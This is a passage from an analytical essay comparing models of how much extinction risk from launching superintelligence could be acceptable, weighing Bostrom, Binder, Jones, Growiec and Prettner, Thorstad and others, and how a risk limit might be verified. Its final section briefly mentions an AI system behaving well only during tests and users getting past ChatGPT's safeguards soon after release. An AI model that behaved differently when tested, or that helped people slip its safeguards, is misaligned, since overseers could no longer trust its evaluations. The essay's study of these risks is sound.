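This trade-off has the same form as the one between transition risk and background risk, but the downside of waiting is larger. On an impersonal view, that downside is mainly the yearly chance that humanity perishes, which may be very small. Bostrom instead uses each person's yearly chance of dying from any cause, which he sets at 2.5% to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years.

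The next table assumes that the risk starts at 20%. The second column gives Bostrom's waiting times, and the last two columns follow from his formulas.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Wait to reach three in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 months | 18.6% | 105 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% | 16 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% | 4.8 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 0.5% | 2.4 years |

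For p* itself to be as low as three in a million, safety research would have to halve the risk every 45 minutes.

Waits are longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. If it improves quickly, the risk is soon low enough, and if it hardly improves at all, people gain little by waiting. If the risk falls by 1% a year, people should launch immediately at a starting risk of 50% but wait about 31 years at 95%. (Bostrom's table mistakenly gives 14.3 years for the 95% case. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found the error by recalculating the figure.) The table rules out ever launching in only one case, when the starting risk is 99% and safety doesn't improve.

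### Impatience, better lives and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds three complications. Many people value benefits less the further off they are, so he first discounts future years by 3% a year. Next he assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. Finally, he makes each additional year worth less than the one before, by valuing a total of X discounted, quality-adjusted years in proportion to X^0.74. The exponent comes from studies of how people value length of life. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, as most people probably would.

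The waiting times below are for a risk that falls by 10% a year. The last column, calculated from Bostrom's assumptions, gives the highest risk worth accepting if safety never improves.

| Model | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Highest acceptable risk without progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 97% |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 44% |
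| And life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 72% |
| And extra years worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 61% |

Discounting future years makes the largest difference. At 3% a year, 40 years of remaining life are worth about 18 years and 1,400 are worth only about 33, so the longer life is less than twice as valuable as the shorter one. The 97% limit therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Discounting also increases the number of cases in which people should never launch, which include any starting risk of 50% or more without safety progress. If the starting risk is 99% and safety improves by only 0.1% a year, the recommended wait is 825 years, which is effectively never for anyone alive today.

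Discounting can also favour an earlier launch. If life afterwards would be much better, an impatient person wants the improvement soon.

These adjustments lower the acceptable risk without bringing it close to the near-zero standard. With all three in place and the risk falling by 10% a year, people who start at a risk of 50% or more should launch when it reaches about 21%. Even if safety work removed 99% of the risk every year, they should launch at 0.6%, about 2,000 times the Compton threshold.

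### Who gains from an early launch

The effects of a delay differ widely between people, which an average doesn't show. Someone of 85 may not survive a ten-year delay. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so in terms of survival they lose almost nothing by waiting a few years for the risk to fall. People who are ill, poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain from a launch than people who are comfortable.

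Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. Under this principle, which philosophers call prioritarianism, a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone who is badly off. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so they have less time to wait. Their populations are younger, but their lower life expectancy more than offsets this.

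The conclusion would change if a life of about 70 years were already complete and further years added little. The young would then have more to lose than the old, because a failed launch could kill them before they reached 70. Bostrom rejects this view, suggesting that extra years seem less valuable now mainly because old age so often brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Although this is good evidence that old people want to go on living, it is weaker evidence that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

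### Fast development, then a short pause

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time before anyone can build superintelligence from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to advance fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can examine the actual system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for just under four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The best pause in this scenario lasts 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

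Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If superintelligence would otherwise be five years away and safety improves by only 5% a year until then, people facing a 20% risk should skip those five years if they can, then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch 3.7 years earlier than planned.

The pause in this example reduces the risk from 20% to about 10%. But the fast early progress is an assumption, and the record of safety work in 2026 gives it only mixed support. If having the finished system helped researchers less than Bostrom expects, there would be less reason to hurry to build it.

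Another version adds safety tests, so that people follow a rule for deciding when to launch based on the results instead of fixing a date. A system with a risk of r fails each test with probability r, and people initially consider seven risk levels from 1% to 99% equally likely. In the scenario above, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In some other scenarios it allows an earlier launch. Bostrom admits that such tests usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

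Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might be less willing to pause again when it mattered. Better chips and algorithms could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI ability when it ended. A pause meant to be temporary could also become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead for safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

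### What people want besides a long life

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds these conclusions reckless, and objects in *Full speed ahead!* that most people care about much besides their own lifespan. He asks what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 an average person would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects most people to find the question absurd, whether the chance is 95%, 20% or 1%. He also complains that Bostrom does not mention consent.

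Häggström offers no survey to support his guess, but the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar objection that doesn't depend on one. He argued in the LessWrong discussion that Bostrom had combined the person-affecting view with a very narrow idea of what is good for a person. People who exist now may want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to remain understandable. Bostrom's calculation of quality-adjusted years omits these wishes, even though the people who hold them matter under a person-affecting view and a patient deciding on surgery could take such wishes into account.

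Bostrom answers that concern for family may lead grandparents to want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, and younger people to want an earlier one for the sake of their parents. This is a reasonable reply about family members who are already alive, but it does not address the wish that humanity should continue. Only extinction would frustrate that wish, so it favours caution. Bostrom says that this wish belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk.

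Participants in the debate disagree about how strongly people want humanity to continue. Some doubt that the wish is strong, citing falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked directly about human extinction did not regard it as uniquely bad. Others reply that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste.

Even moderate concern for future generations could justify a much longer wait. One commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect those generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from 18.6% to about 6%.

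Häggström also calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it allows Bostrom to publish an argument for haste and then disown it. The charge is only partly fair, since Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle and writes that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. But his abstract opens by presenting the surgery comparison as fact and mentions the person-affecting view only in the next sentence. The economics blog Marginal Revolution introduced the paper by reprinting that abstract in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Kulveit predicted that people would quote the comparison without its qualifications.

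### Killing 97% so that 3% can live longer

According to a footnote in Bostrom's paper, the risk in the model could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. One commenter on the forum version objected that if a 97% chance of everyone dying is worth taking, then so is killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call that monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it to the gamble, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

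Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy on the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The later models add considerations that it omits. He also suggested that killing a random group of people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to an unequal outcome, in which some live and others die, even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

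The first part of this reply is correct, but the later models weaken the objection without removing it. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching at a risk of 32% is still justified under the basic timing model, so the commenter could restate the objection with 32% in place of 97%. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance does not help much either, because launching superintelligence is a deliberate act by people who know the risk. The point about inequality is more persuasive because it gives us a reason to dislike the certain deaths that doesn't apply to the gamble, although it does little to make the gamble attractive.

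Another commenter imagined an earlier generation reasoning in the same way. Suppose people in 1300 had 30 years left on average, and an alchemist offered them a potion with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years and a 95% chance of killing them all. Drinking it would raise their remaining life expectancy from 30 years to 70, so under the simple model they should drink it. If they had, we would almost certainly never have existed. Someone who accepts the person-affecting view without qualification has to say that this would have been no loss.

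### Which assumptions carry the result

Bostrom says in the forum discussion that he chose the life expectancy of 1,400 years after success somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point. Raising it makes little difference. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people in the basic model should launch at a risk of 18.6% if success brings 1,400 years and at 19.2% if it brings a million. If the risk starts at 20%, lowering the life expectancy to 200 years extends the wait only from eight months to two and a half years. A modest benefit, such as a life expectancy of 60 years, changes the answer substantially, extending the wait to almost 11 years and lowering the risk at launch to about 6%.

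The assumption that death rates are constant matters at least as much. A rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan but far too many early deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year, because most people are young or middle-aged. With that rate in the same calculation, people should launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 18.6%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% becomes about 11 years. Death rates would rise as today's population aged, which would shorten the wait somewhat, but Bostrom's model clearly overestimates the harm of a short delay.

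The result also depends on people having no other way to live much longer. If they had an even chance of gaining the same 1,400 years through ordinary medical research, their life expectancy without superintelligence would be about 720 years, and the simple limit would fall from 97% to 49%. Bostrom does test a sharp fall in death rates at the time superintelligence becomes possible. In the scenario described above, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 if he also halves the discount rate. A commenter objected that he never estimates how likely such a fall is. Bostrom replied that ageing research has made slow progress so far and that very few people use cryonics (preserving bodies or brains in the hope of later revival), though he thinks there is a fair chance that present methods already work.

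Another commenter argued that AI could bring large medical benefits without being both fully general and autonomous. This may be the most useful point for regulators. The near-zero standard restricts the creation of superintelligence but leaves people free to use weaker AI to study ageing. People would therefore lose only the additional life that superintelligence would provide beyond what weaker AI could.

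Bostrom's averages also depend on everyone receiving the new treatments. If only one person in a hundred did, average life expectancy after success would still be about 54 years, and the simple limit would be 25%. At that limit, the other 99% would face a one-in-four chance of death for no benefit. Bostrom also notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would raise the acceptable chance of misalignment, while commenters pointed to fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude, which would lower it.

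If the choice were now or never, none of these changes would bring the limit close to three in a million. Even if success added 20 years to the lives of one person in ten and gave nothing to anyone else, the simple limit would be nearly 5%. But the near-zero standard allows a later launch, so how much people alive today would lose under it depends mostly on how quickly safety research advances. If the risk started at 20% and fell by 90% a year, it would reach the Compton threshold in under five years, during which about 4% of people alive today would die at present rates. If it fell by 10% a year, it would take 105 years, and almost no one alive today would live to benefit.

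## Weighing the limit when future generations count

If we count only people alive today, launching superintelligence can be justified at a risk of up to 97%. But almost everyone who could ever live is yet to be born. On the impersonal view, their lives count as much as ours, and extinction would prevent all of them. This is a powerful reason for patience, but a weaker reason to insist on a limit as low as three in a million, because humanity could also die out while it waits.

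### A delay of ten million years

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses about a hundred trillion potential lives. He still argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades wastes only a tiny fraction of the lives they could support, while extinction wastes all of them. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

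If the future could last a billion years and each year is worth the same, removing a 1% existential risk would be worth a delay of ten million years, and removing a risk of three in a million would be worth a delay of 3,000 years. Even the Compton threshold would then be too loose, because people who had met it should still wait for as long as safety work could lower the risk further.

The calculation leaves out other existential risks during the delay. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have only about a 5% chance of surviving those 3,000 years. Bostrom now stresses that not building superintelligence is risky too, and he expects the background risk to grow as technologies other than AI become more powerful.

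### When to stop waiting

Binder's 2021 model finds the point at which further waiting does more harm than good. Let h be the background risk per year, p₀ the transition risk today, and k the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it. If people launch after t years, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt)).

Suppose the transition risk has fallen to p. Waiting a moment longer removes transition risk at the rate kp, but exposes the remaining 1 − p chance of success to background risk at the rate h. The two effects balance when kp = h(1 − p), so people should launch once the risk has fallen to

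p* = h/(h + k).

The starting risk affects how long people have to wait, but not the risk level at which they should stop waiting. Binder assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk for good, and that all successful futures are equally valuable.

If background risk is 0.1% a year, and safety work reduces a transition risk of 20% at a continuous rate of 10% a year, the best stopping point is a transition risk of 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, which takes about 30 years to reach. Reaching three in a million would take about 111 years. This is slightly longer than the 105 years needed if the risk falls by a full 10% each year, because a continuous rate of 10% lowers it by only about 9.5% a year. The extra 81 years would add about 8% of background risk to remove a transition risk of about 1%.

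The table applies the same formula to other cases, all starting from a transition risk of 20%.

| Background risk per year | Yearly rate of safety progress | Best limit | Wait | Chance of survival | Wait for three in a million | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 30 years | 96.1% | 111 years | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% | 9 years | 98.9% | 22 years | 97.8% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 79 years | 84.0% | 1,111 years | 32.9% |
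| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | None | 80.0% | 11,107 years | Below 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% | 53 years | 99.4% | 111 years | 98.9% |
| 0.0001% | 10% | 10 in 1 million | 99 years | 99.99% | 111 years | 99.99% |

In the main example, too much caution does much less harm than haste. Launching at once gives an 80% chance of survival. Waiting seven years, until the risk falls to 10%, raises that to 89.4%, and waiting for the Compton threshold gives 89.5%. The 10% limit is ten times too loose and the Compton threshold is 3,300 times too strict, yet they reduce the chance of survival by about the same amount. Someone who is unsure of the right limit should err towards a low one, as long as safety work is making steady progress.

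If safety work stalls, this advice fails badly. With progress of 1% a year, people who held out for a risk of three in a million would wait over a thousand years and probably not survive to launch anything. With progress below 0.4% a year, people facing a 20% risk should launch immediately. Binder points out that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, people should eventually launch however dangerous the system is, since extinction is otherwise certain. That conclusion follows from the model, but it depends on people having no other way to reduce the background risk.

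Binder also warns that a new safety technique could increase existential risk. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war might put its own background risk at 1% a year. It would then launch an intelligence explosion once the existential risk of doing so fell to 9%, although humanity as a whole should wait until it fell to 1%. A technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% would lead the government to launch sooner. In the model, however, the risk would have fallen to 9% within three years even without the technique, and the government would have launched then. Publishing the technique therefore does harm only if something else would have restrained the government in the meantime.

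### How large the background risk is

A background risk of 0.1% a year is a common assumption. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, used it as the chance of human extinction. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply a slightly lower background risk. He put the total existential risk over a century at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, which leaves roughly 0.07% a year for everything else.

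Most of that comes from human activity. *The Precipice* puts the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers at only one in 10,000 per century. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that if these were the only other dangers, a year's delay would add about 0.0001% of risk, far less than a year of safety research might remove. Even then, the best limit in Binder's model is about ten in a million, so the Compton threshold is still slightly too strict, but the loss from keeping to it would be only about five in a million.

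Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, think humanity's expected lifespan would be at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural risks, and that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten it by a factor of ten or a hundred. An expected lifespan of 10,000 years corresponds to a background risk of 0.01% a year. At that rate, the best limit is about 0.1%, and waiting for the risk to fall to three in a million instead would lower the chance of survival by half a percentage point.

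At the other extreme, the physician John Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, considers a world in which 3,000 molecular biologists could engineer a plague that would end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. That world has a background risk of 0.3% a year and an even chance of lasting 231 years. With 30,000 such biologists, it has an even chance of lasting 23 years. Binder's formula gives a limit of 3% with 3,000 biologists and 23% with 30,000, so people in the second world facing a 20% transition risk should launch at once.

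Sotos's numbers are invented for illustration, and he counts the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so they overstate the existential risk if people could rebuild. He also doesn't want anyone to hurry. He thinks building a benevolent superintelligence for protection is unrealistic, and recommends restricting the dangerous tools themselves. That would protect people from both malicious biologists and a hostile AI, and it would make waiting safer. In the main example, halving the background risk would raise the chance of survival under the Compton threshold from 89.5% to 94.6%. Anyone who wants a near-zero limit on AI risk therefore has a strong reason to spend heavily on preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

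### Whether safety work can be finished

Binder's limit is above zero partly because he assumes that safety work has diminishing returns. If the work cuts risk by 10% a year, the first year lowers a 20% risk by about two percentage points, but a year's work on a 1% risk lowers it by only a tenth of a point. The risk never reaches zero, so at some stage the next improvement is too small to be worth the wait.

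McAleese guesses that progress will be roughly linear instead. He starts from a 50% chance that superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe, and supposes that each year of research removes one percentage point. He would count the problem as solved when the risk reaches about one in 1,000, after about 50 years. On a linear path, the last year of research removes as much risk as the first, so people should keep waiting until the transition risk is gone, provided the background risk is below 1% a year. From a starting risk of 20%, they would wait 20 years and have a 98% chance of survival.

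Safety might also come from a single discovery, which is roughly how the fear that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere ended. Suppose gradual work achieves nothing, but each year there is a 2% chance of a breakthrough that removes nearly all the transition risk. If the background risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the chance that the breakthrough comes first is 2/(2 + 0.1), or about 95%. People should therefore wait for the breakthrough whenever the present transition risk is above about 5%, and launch when it arrives and the risk is near zero.

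The impersonal view thus supports a near-zero limit if people can solve the safety problem outright, and a limit nearer 1% if they can only make it steadily less severe. McAleese offers no strong evidence for the linear path, and the mixed results of safety research up to 2026 don't show which path is right.

### Growth against extinction

Binder counts only whether humanity survives. Economists also ask how well people would live, which depends on how much a very rich society would gain from becoming richer still. The economist Charles Jones built two models of the choice in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024.

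In Jones's simpler model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction. American estimates of what people will pay for safety put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, and they should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches ten, the ratio of growth to risk.

How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. In that case, they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the risk is 2% a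 year instead of 1%, they shouldn't use the AI at all, because the ratio falls to five and a year of life is already worth six.

The difference is so large because wellbeing has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. In Jones's model, unlimited wealth would make a year of life only about 17% better than it is for an average American now if γ is 2, and about 8% better if γ is 3. People therefore have little reason to risk much of what they have for more wealth.

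Jones's richer model treats extinction as a one-off risk at launch and compares AI with ordinary growth of 2% a year. It counts future people but discounts their wellbeing. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Curvature of utility (γ) | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
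| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make far more difference than wealth. Halving the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and the value of extra years has no upper bound. Jones also finds that giving the future more weight can lower or raise the limit. With γ at 3 and unlimited consumption, reducing the discount rate lowers the limit from 2.6% to 0.9%, and the limit approaches zero as the discount rate does. If AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction in the discount rate raises the limit to 91%.

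That last result depends on an assumption about population as well as on concern for future generations. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. In his second example, which has no endless growth, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. The population is then twice as large, and a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50%. But if births fell so that the population stayed the same size, longer lives would not add to the total years of human life. Old people would live years that new people would otherwise have lived, and the impersonal view values both equally. The limit in the table would then fall from 29% back to 4.9%. Long life is therefore a strong reason to take risks for the sake of people alive now, but a much weaker one for the sake of people in general.

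Jones's limits are for a choice between launching now and never launching. He says that delaying may be better while the risk is still falling, and that his calculations apply once people can't lower it any further. A government facing a 4% risk that more research would soon halve shouldn't go ahead just because the risk is below the 4.9% limit. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added the option of a pause to the model, and with corrected code released in August 2025, pausing was best in some cases.

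### A limit of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner use a similar method but reach a much stricter limit. In their model, a benevolent planner decides whether to let AI take over the economy. The takeover would raise consumption growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, but there is some chance that the AI is misaligned and everyone dies immediately. With curvature of 1.5 and the future discounted at 3% a year, the planner should allow the takeover only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%.

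The limit again depends mainly on curvature. It is 45% at a curvature of 1 and about 12 in a million at a curvature of 2. If the planner also discounts the future by only 0.2% a year, the limit falls to two in a million. That is almost exactly the Compton threshold, though the model has nothing to do with the atomic bomb.

This is weaker support for the near-zero standard than it looks. With the same curvature of 2, Jones accepts a risk of nearly 5%, and faster growth can't explain the gap because it should make the planner accept more risk. The gap comes mainly from how well off people already are in each model. Growiec and Prettner assume that life at bare subsistence is worth no more than death. Their results can be reproduced by setting today's consumption at about 47,000 times that level, as if a person could subsist on roughly a dollar a year. With curvature of 1.5, people today would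 then already have more than 99.5% of the maximum possible wellbeing, so AI could add almost nothing.

The same starting point makes a year of life worth about 430 years of average consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If yearly consumption is $40,000, as Jones assumes, a year of life is worth about $17 million instead of $250,000. Using Jones's value of life in Growiec and Prettner's calculation raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%, and at a curvature of 2, from 12 in a million to about 8%.

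These estimates are based on what individuals will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, and there may still be good reasons to value humanity's survival more highly. Growiec and Prettner observe that people may rightly fear extinction more than an equal chance of their own death, because a population can replace individuals but not itself. Jones concedes that many people see a 10% chance of extinction as worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which would justify stricter limits. But a limit of 0.28% would then depend on a moral judgement about extinction, with little support from the economics of growth.

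Discounting at 3% also fits poorly with the idea that future generations count equally. In the same model, the planner would accept humanity's certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because at that discount rate a year of life so far ahead has less than 0.3% of the weight of one today. A planner who gave every generation the same weight would find that unacceptable. Growiec and Prettner are more persuasive about dangers that continue after the launch. If the yearly risk of extinction keeps rising as the economy grows, their planner should never go ahead, however small the initial risk.

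### If the danger never passes

Bostrom's argument for long delays depends on humanity having a long future to protect. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad (2023) argues that people who believe existential risk is high are not entitled to assume such a future. If every century of human life has value v and carries the same risk of extinction, r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. That equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% a century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

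It follows that making this century safer cannot add very much value. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The larger cut removes more danger now, but the future it protects is also more dangerous. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) lists neglect of background risk among the errors that make reducing existential risk seem more valuable than it is.

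In *Astronomical Waste*, removing one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of ten million years. If the future is worth only four centuries, the same reduction is worth a delay of four years, and removing a risk of three in a million is worth a delay of less than eleven hours.

The usual reply is that risk is high now because people have acquired destructive technology before learning to manage it, but will fall to a very low level if they survive this period. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards. Cutting the present century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life, or 160 if the later risk is 0.01%. These large values depend on the dangerous period being short. If it lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly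 die out before the risk falls.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. He finds that writers who expect humanity to grow wiser say little about how this would reduce the risk a hundredfold or more. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies grow richer, they care less about extra consumption and spend more on safety, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad takes this economic argument more seriously, but he objects that new technology causes most of the danger, that safety technology can itself be dangerous, and that countries tend to leave the cost of global safety to others.

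These objections are serious, but they don't show that the risk will stay high, and the reply doesn't require certainty that it will fall. If there is a 10% chance that the risk drops to 0.01% per century after the transition, the future is worth about 1,000 centuries on average instead of four. Thorstad's argument is therefore much weaker against someone who thinks a vast future has a fair chance than against someone who takes it for granted.

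Thorstad sets aside one reason to expect lasting safety, that AI itself might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage every other risk. Binder's case for launching at 1% depends on this possibility.

Binder's model can be changed so that a successful launch reduces the background risk from h to h′ without ending it. If people want humanity to last as long as possible on average, the best limit then becomes (h − h′)/(h + k). In the main example, a superintelligence that removed half the background risk would lower the limit from 1% to 0.5%. If it removed none, survival would not justify any transition risk, and people would have to defend the launch by its other benefits, as Jones does. Thorstad's challenge therefore weakens the case for haste as well as the case for extreme caution. And if Aschenbrenner is right that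 background risk will fall without superintelligence, waiting adds less risk. If the background risk started at 0.1% a year and declined by 5% a year, even an endless wait would add only about 2%.

### The limits side by side

The table lists the limits derived above. Binder's formula starts from a transition risk of 20%, and "curvature" is the curvature of utility.

| Highest acceptable risk | Source of the calculation | Main assumption |
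|---|---|---|
| Zero | *Astronomical Waste* | Waiting adds no background risk and safety work always helps |
| 1% | Binder | Background risk of 0.1% a year, safety progress of 10% a year |
| 0.2% | Binder | The same, with safety progress of 50% a year |
| 9% | Binder | The same, with safety progress of 1% a year |
| 50%, so launch now | Binder | The same, with safety progress of 0.1% a year |
| 0.1% | Binder | Background risk of 0.01% a year, safety progress of 10% |
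| 10 in 1 million | Binder | Natural background risks only, safety progress of 10% |
| 3% to 23% | Binder, with Sotos's figures | Between 3,000 and 30,000 people able to end civilisation |
| 9% | Binder | A government that puts its own background risk at 1% a year |
| Zero | McAleese's linear path | Research removes one percentage point a year until none is left |
| 5% before a breakthrough, near zero after | Binder, adapted | A 2% chance each year of solving the problem outright |
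| 0.5% | Binder, adapted | Superintelligence removes half of a 0.1% background risk |
| Zero | Binder, adapted | Superintelligence removes no background risk and only survival counts |
| 33% or 4% in total | Jones | Extinction risk of 1% per year of use, curvature of 1 or 2 |
| Zero | Jones | Extinction risk of 2% per year of use |
| 35%, 4.9% or 1.9% | Jones | One-off risk, 10% growth, curvature of about 1, 2 or 3 |
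| 93%, 7.1% or 2.6% | Jones | The same, with unlimited consumption at once |
| 57%, 29% or 26.5% | Jones | 10% growth, half the death rate and a larger population |
| 0.9% | Jones | Unlimited consumption, curvature of 3, little discounting |
| 91% | Jones | The same, with half the death rate and a growing population |
| 50% | Jones | Lives twice as long, constant births, no discounting |
| 45%, 0.28% or 12 in 1 million | Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth, 3% discounting, curvature of 1, 1.5 or 2 |
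| 2 in 1 million | Growiec and Prettner | Curvature of 2, discounting of 0.2% |
| 16% or 8% | Growiec and Prettner, adapted | Jones's value of life, 3% discounting, curvature of 1.5 or 2 |

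## Showing that the limit has been met

Whatever limit a government chose, somebody would have to show that a particular system met it. In other industries, makers do this by running tests, by arguing from well-understood science, by consulting experts or, for some software, by mathematical proof. These methods are much harder to use when the acceptable risk is three in a million and the disaster can happen only once.

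### A million trials without a failure

Engineers can put an upper bound on a failure rate even if they have never seen a failure. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it runs, and that one run doesn't affect another. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for a large n gives

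p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, we can be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%. Getting down to three in a million takes a million clean runs, or nearly 1.6 million if one of them fails.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in. The paper concludes that the car's failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. The "probably" is needed because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of covering the distance without a failure. The 95% upper confidence bound is three failures in a million miles. The paper adds that the record counts only while conditions stay the same, so it would no longer apply if other drivers became more aggressive around driverless cars.

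Nobody can run such a series of trials for superintelligence, because each representative trial would be a real transition, and a failure might leave no one able to run another. Even a successful transition would be one trial, and by the same reasoning it would show only that the risk had been below 95%.

Developers can run millions of tests on weaker models, but they have to assume that the results carry over to stronger ones. That assumption may fail because a system might behave well only during tests and because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, powerful AI will itself change the world in which people use it. Testing can also miss faults that users find quickly. OpenAI's testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit, considers testing crucial for finding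 failures but thinks it cannot show that important kinds of failure are absent.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

When engineers can't test something, they rely on theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and a better understanding of structures later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Theory can support a claim about a bridge before anyone builds it, so it might do the same for superintelligence. But the theory may be wrong, and when it predicts a very small risk, the chance that it is wrong can matter more than the prediction.

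Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much more. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The first is only about one in a billion, so the total is also about one in 100,000, which is more than three times the Compton threshold and 10,000 times the figure in the report. Lowering the report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would hardly change the total, because nearly all the risk comes from the possible flaw.

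Ord and colleagues used a lower figure in their example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The total is then just over one in a million, which would meet the threshold. The result therefore depends on how dangerous the technology is if the safety argument is flawed. The table shows how reliable an argument must be to keep the total below three in a million, assuming that a sound argument leaves no risk.

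| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Highest acceptable chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 333 |
| 1% | About 1 in 3,300 |
| 10% | About 1 in 33,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 167,000 |

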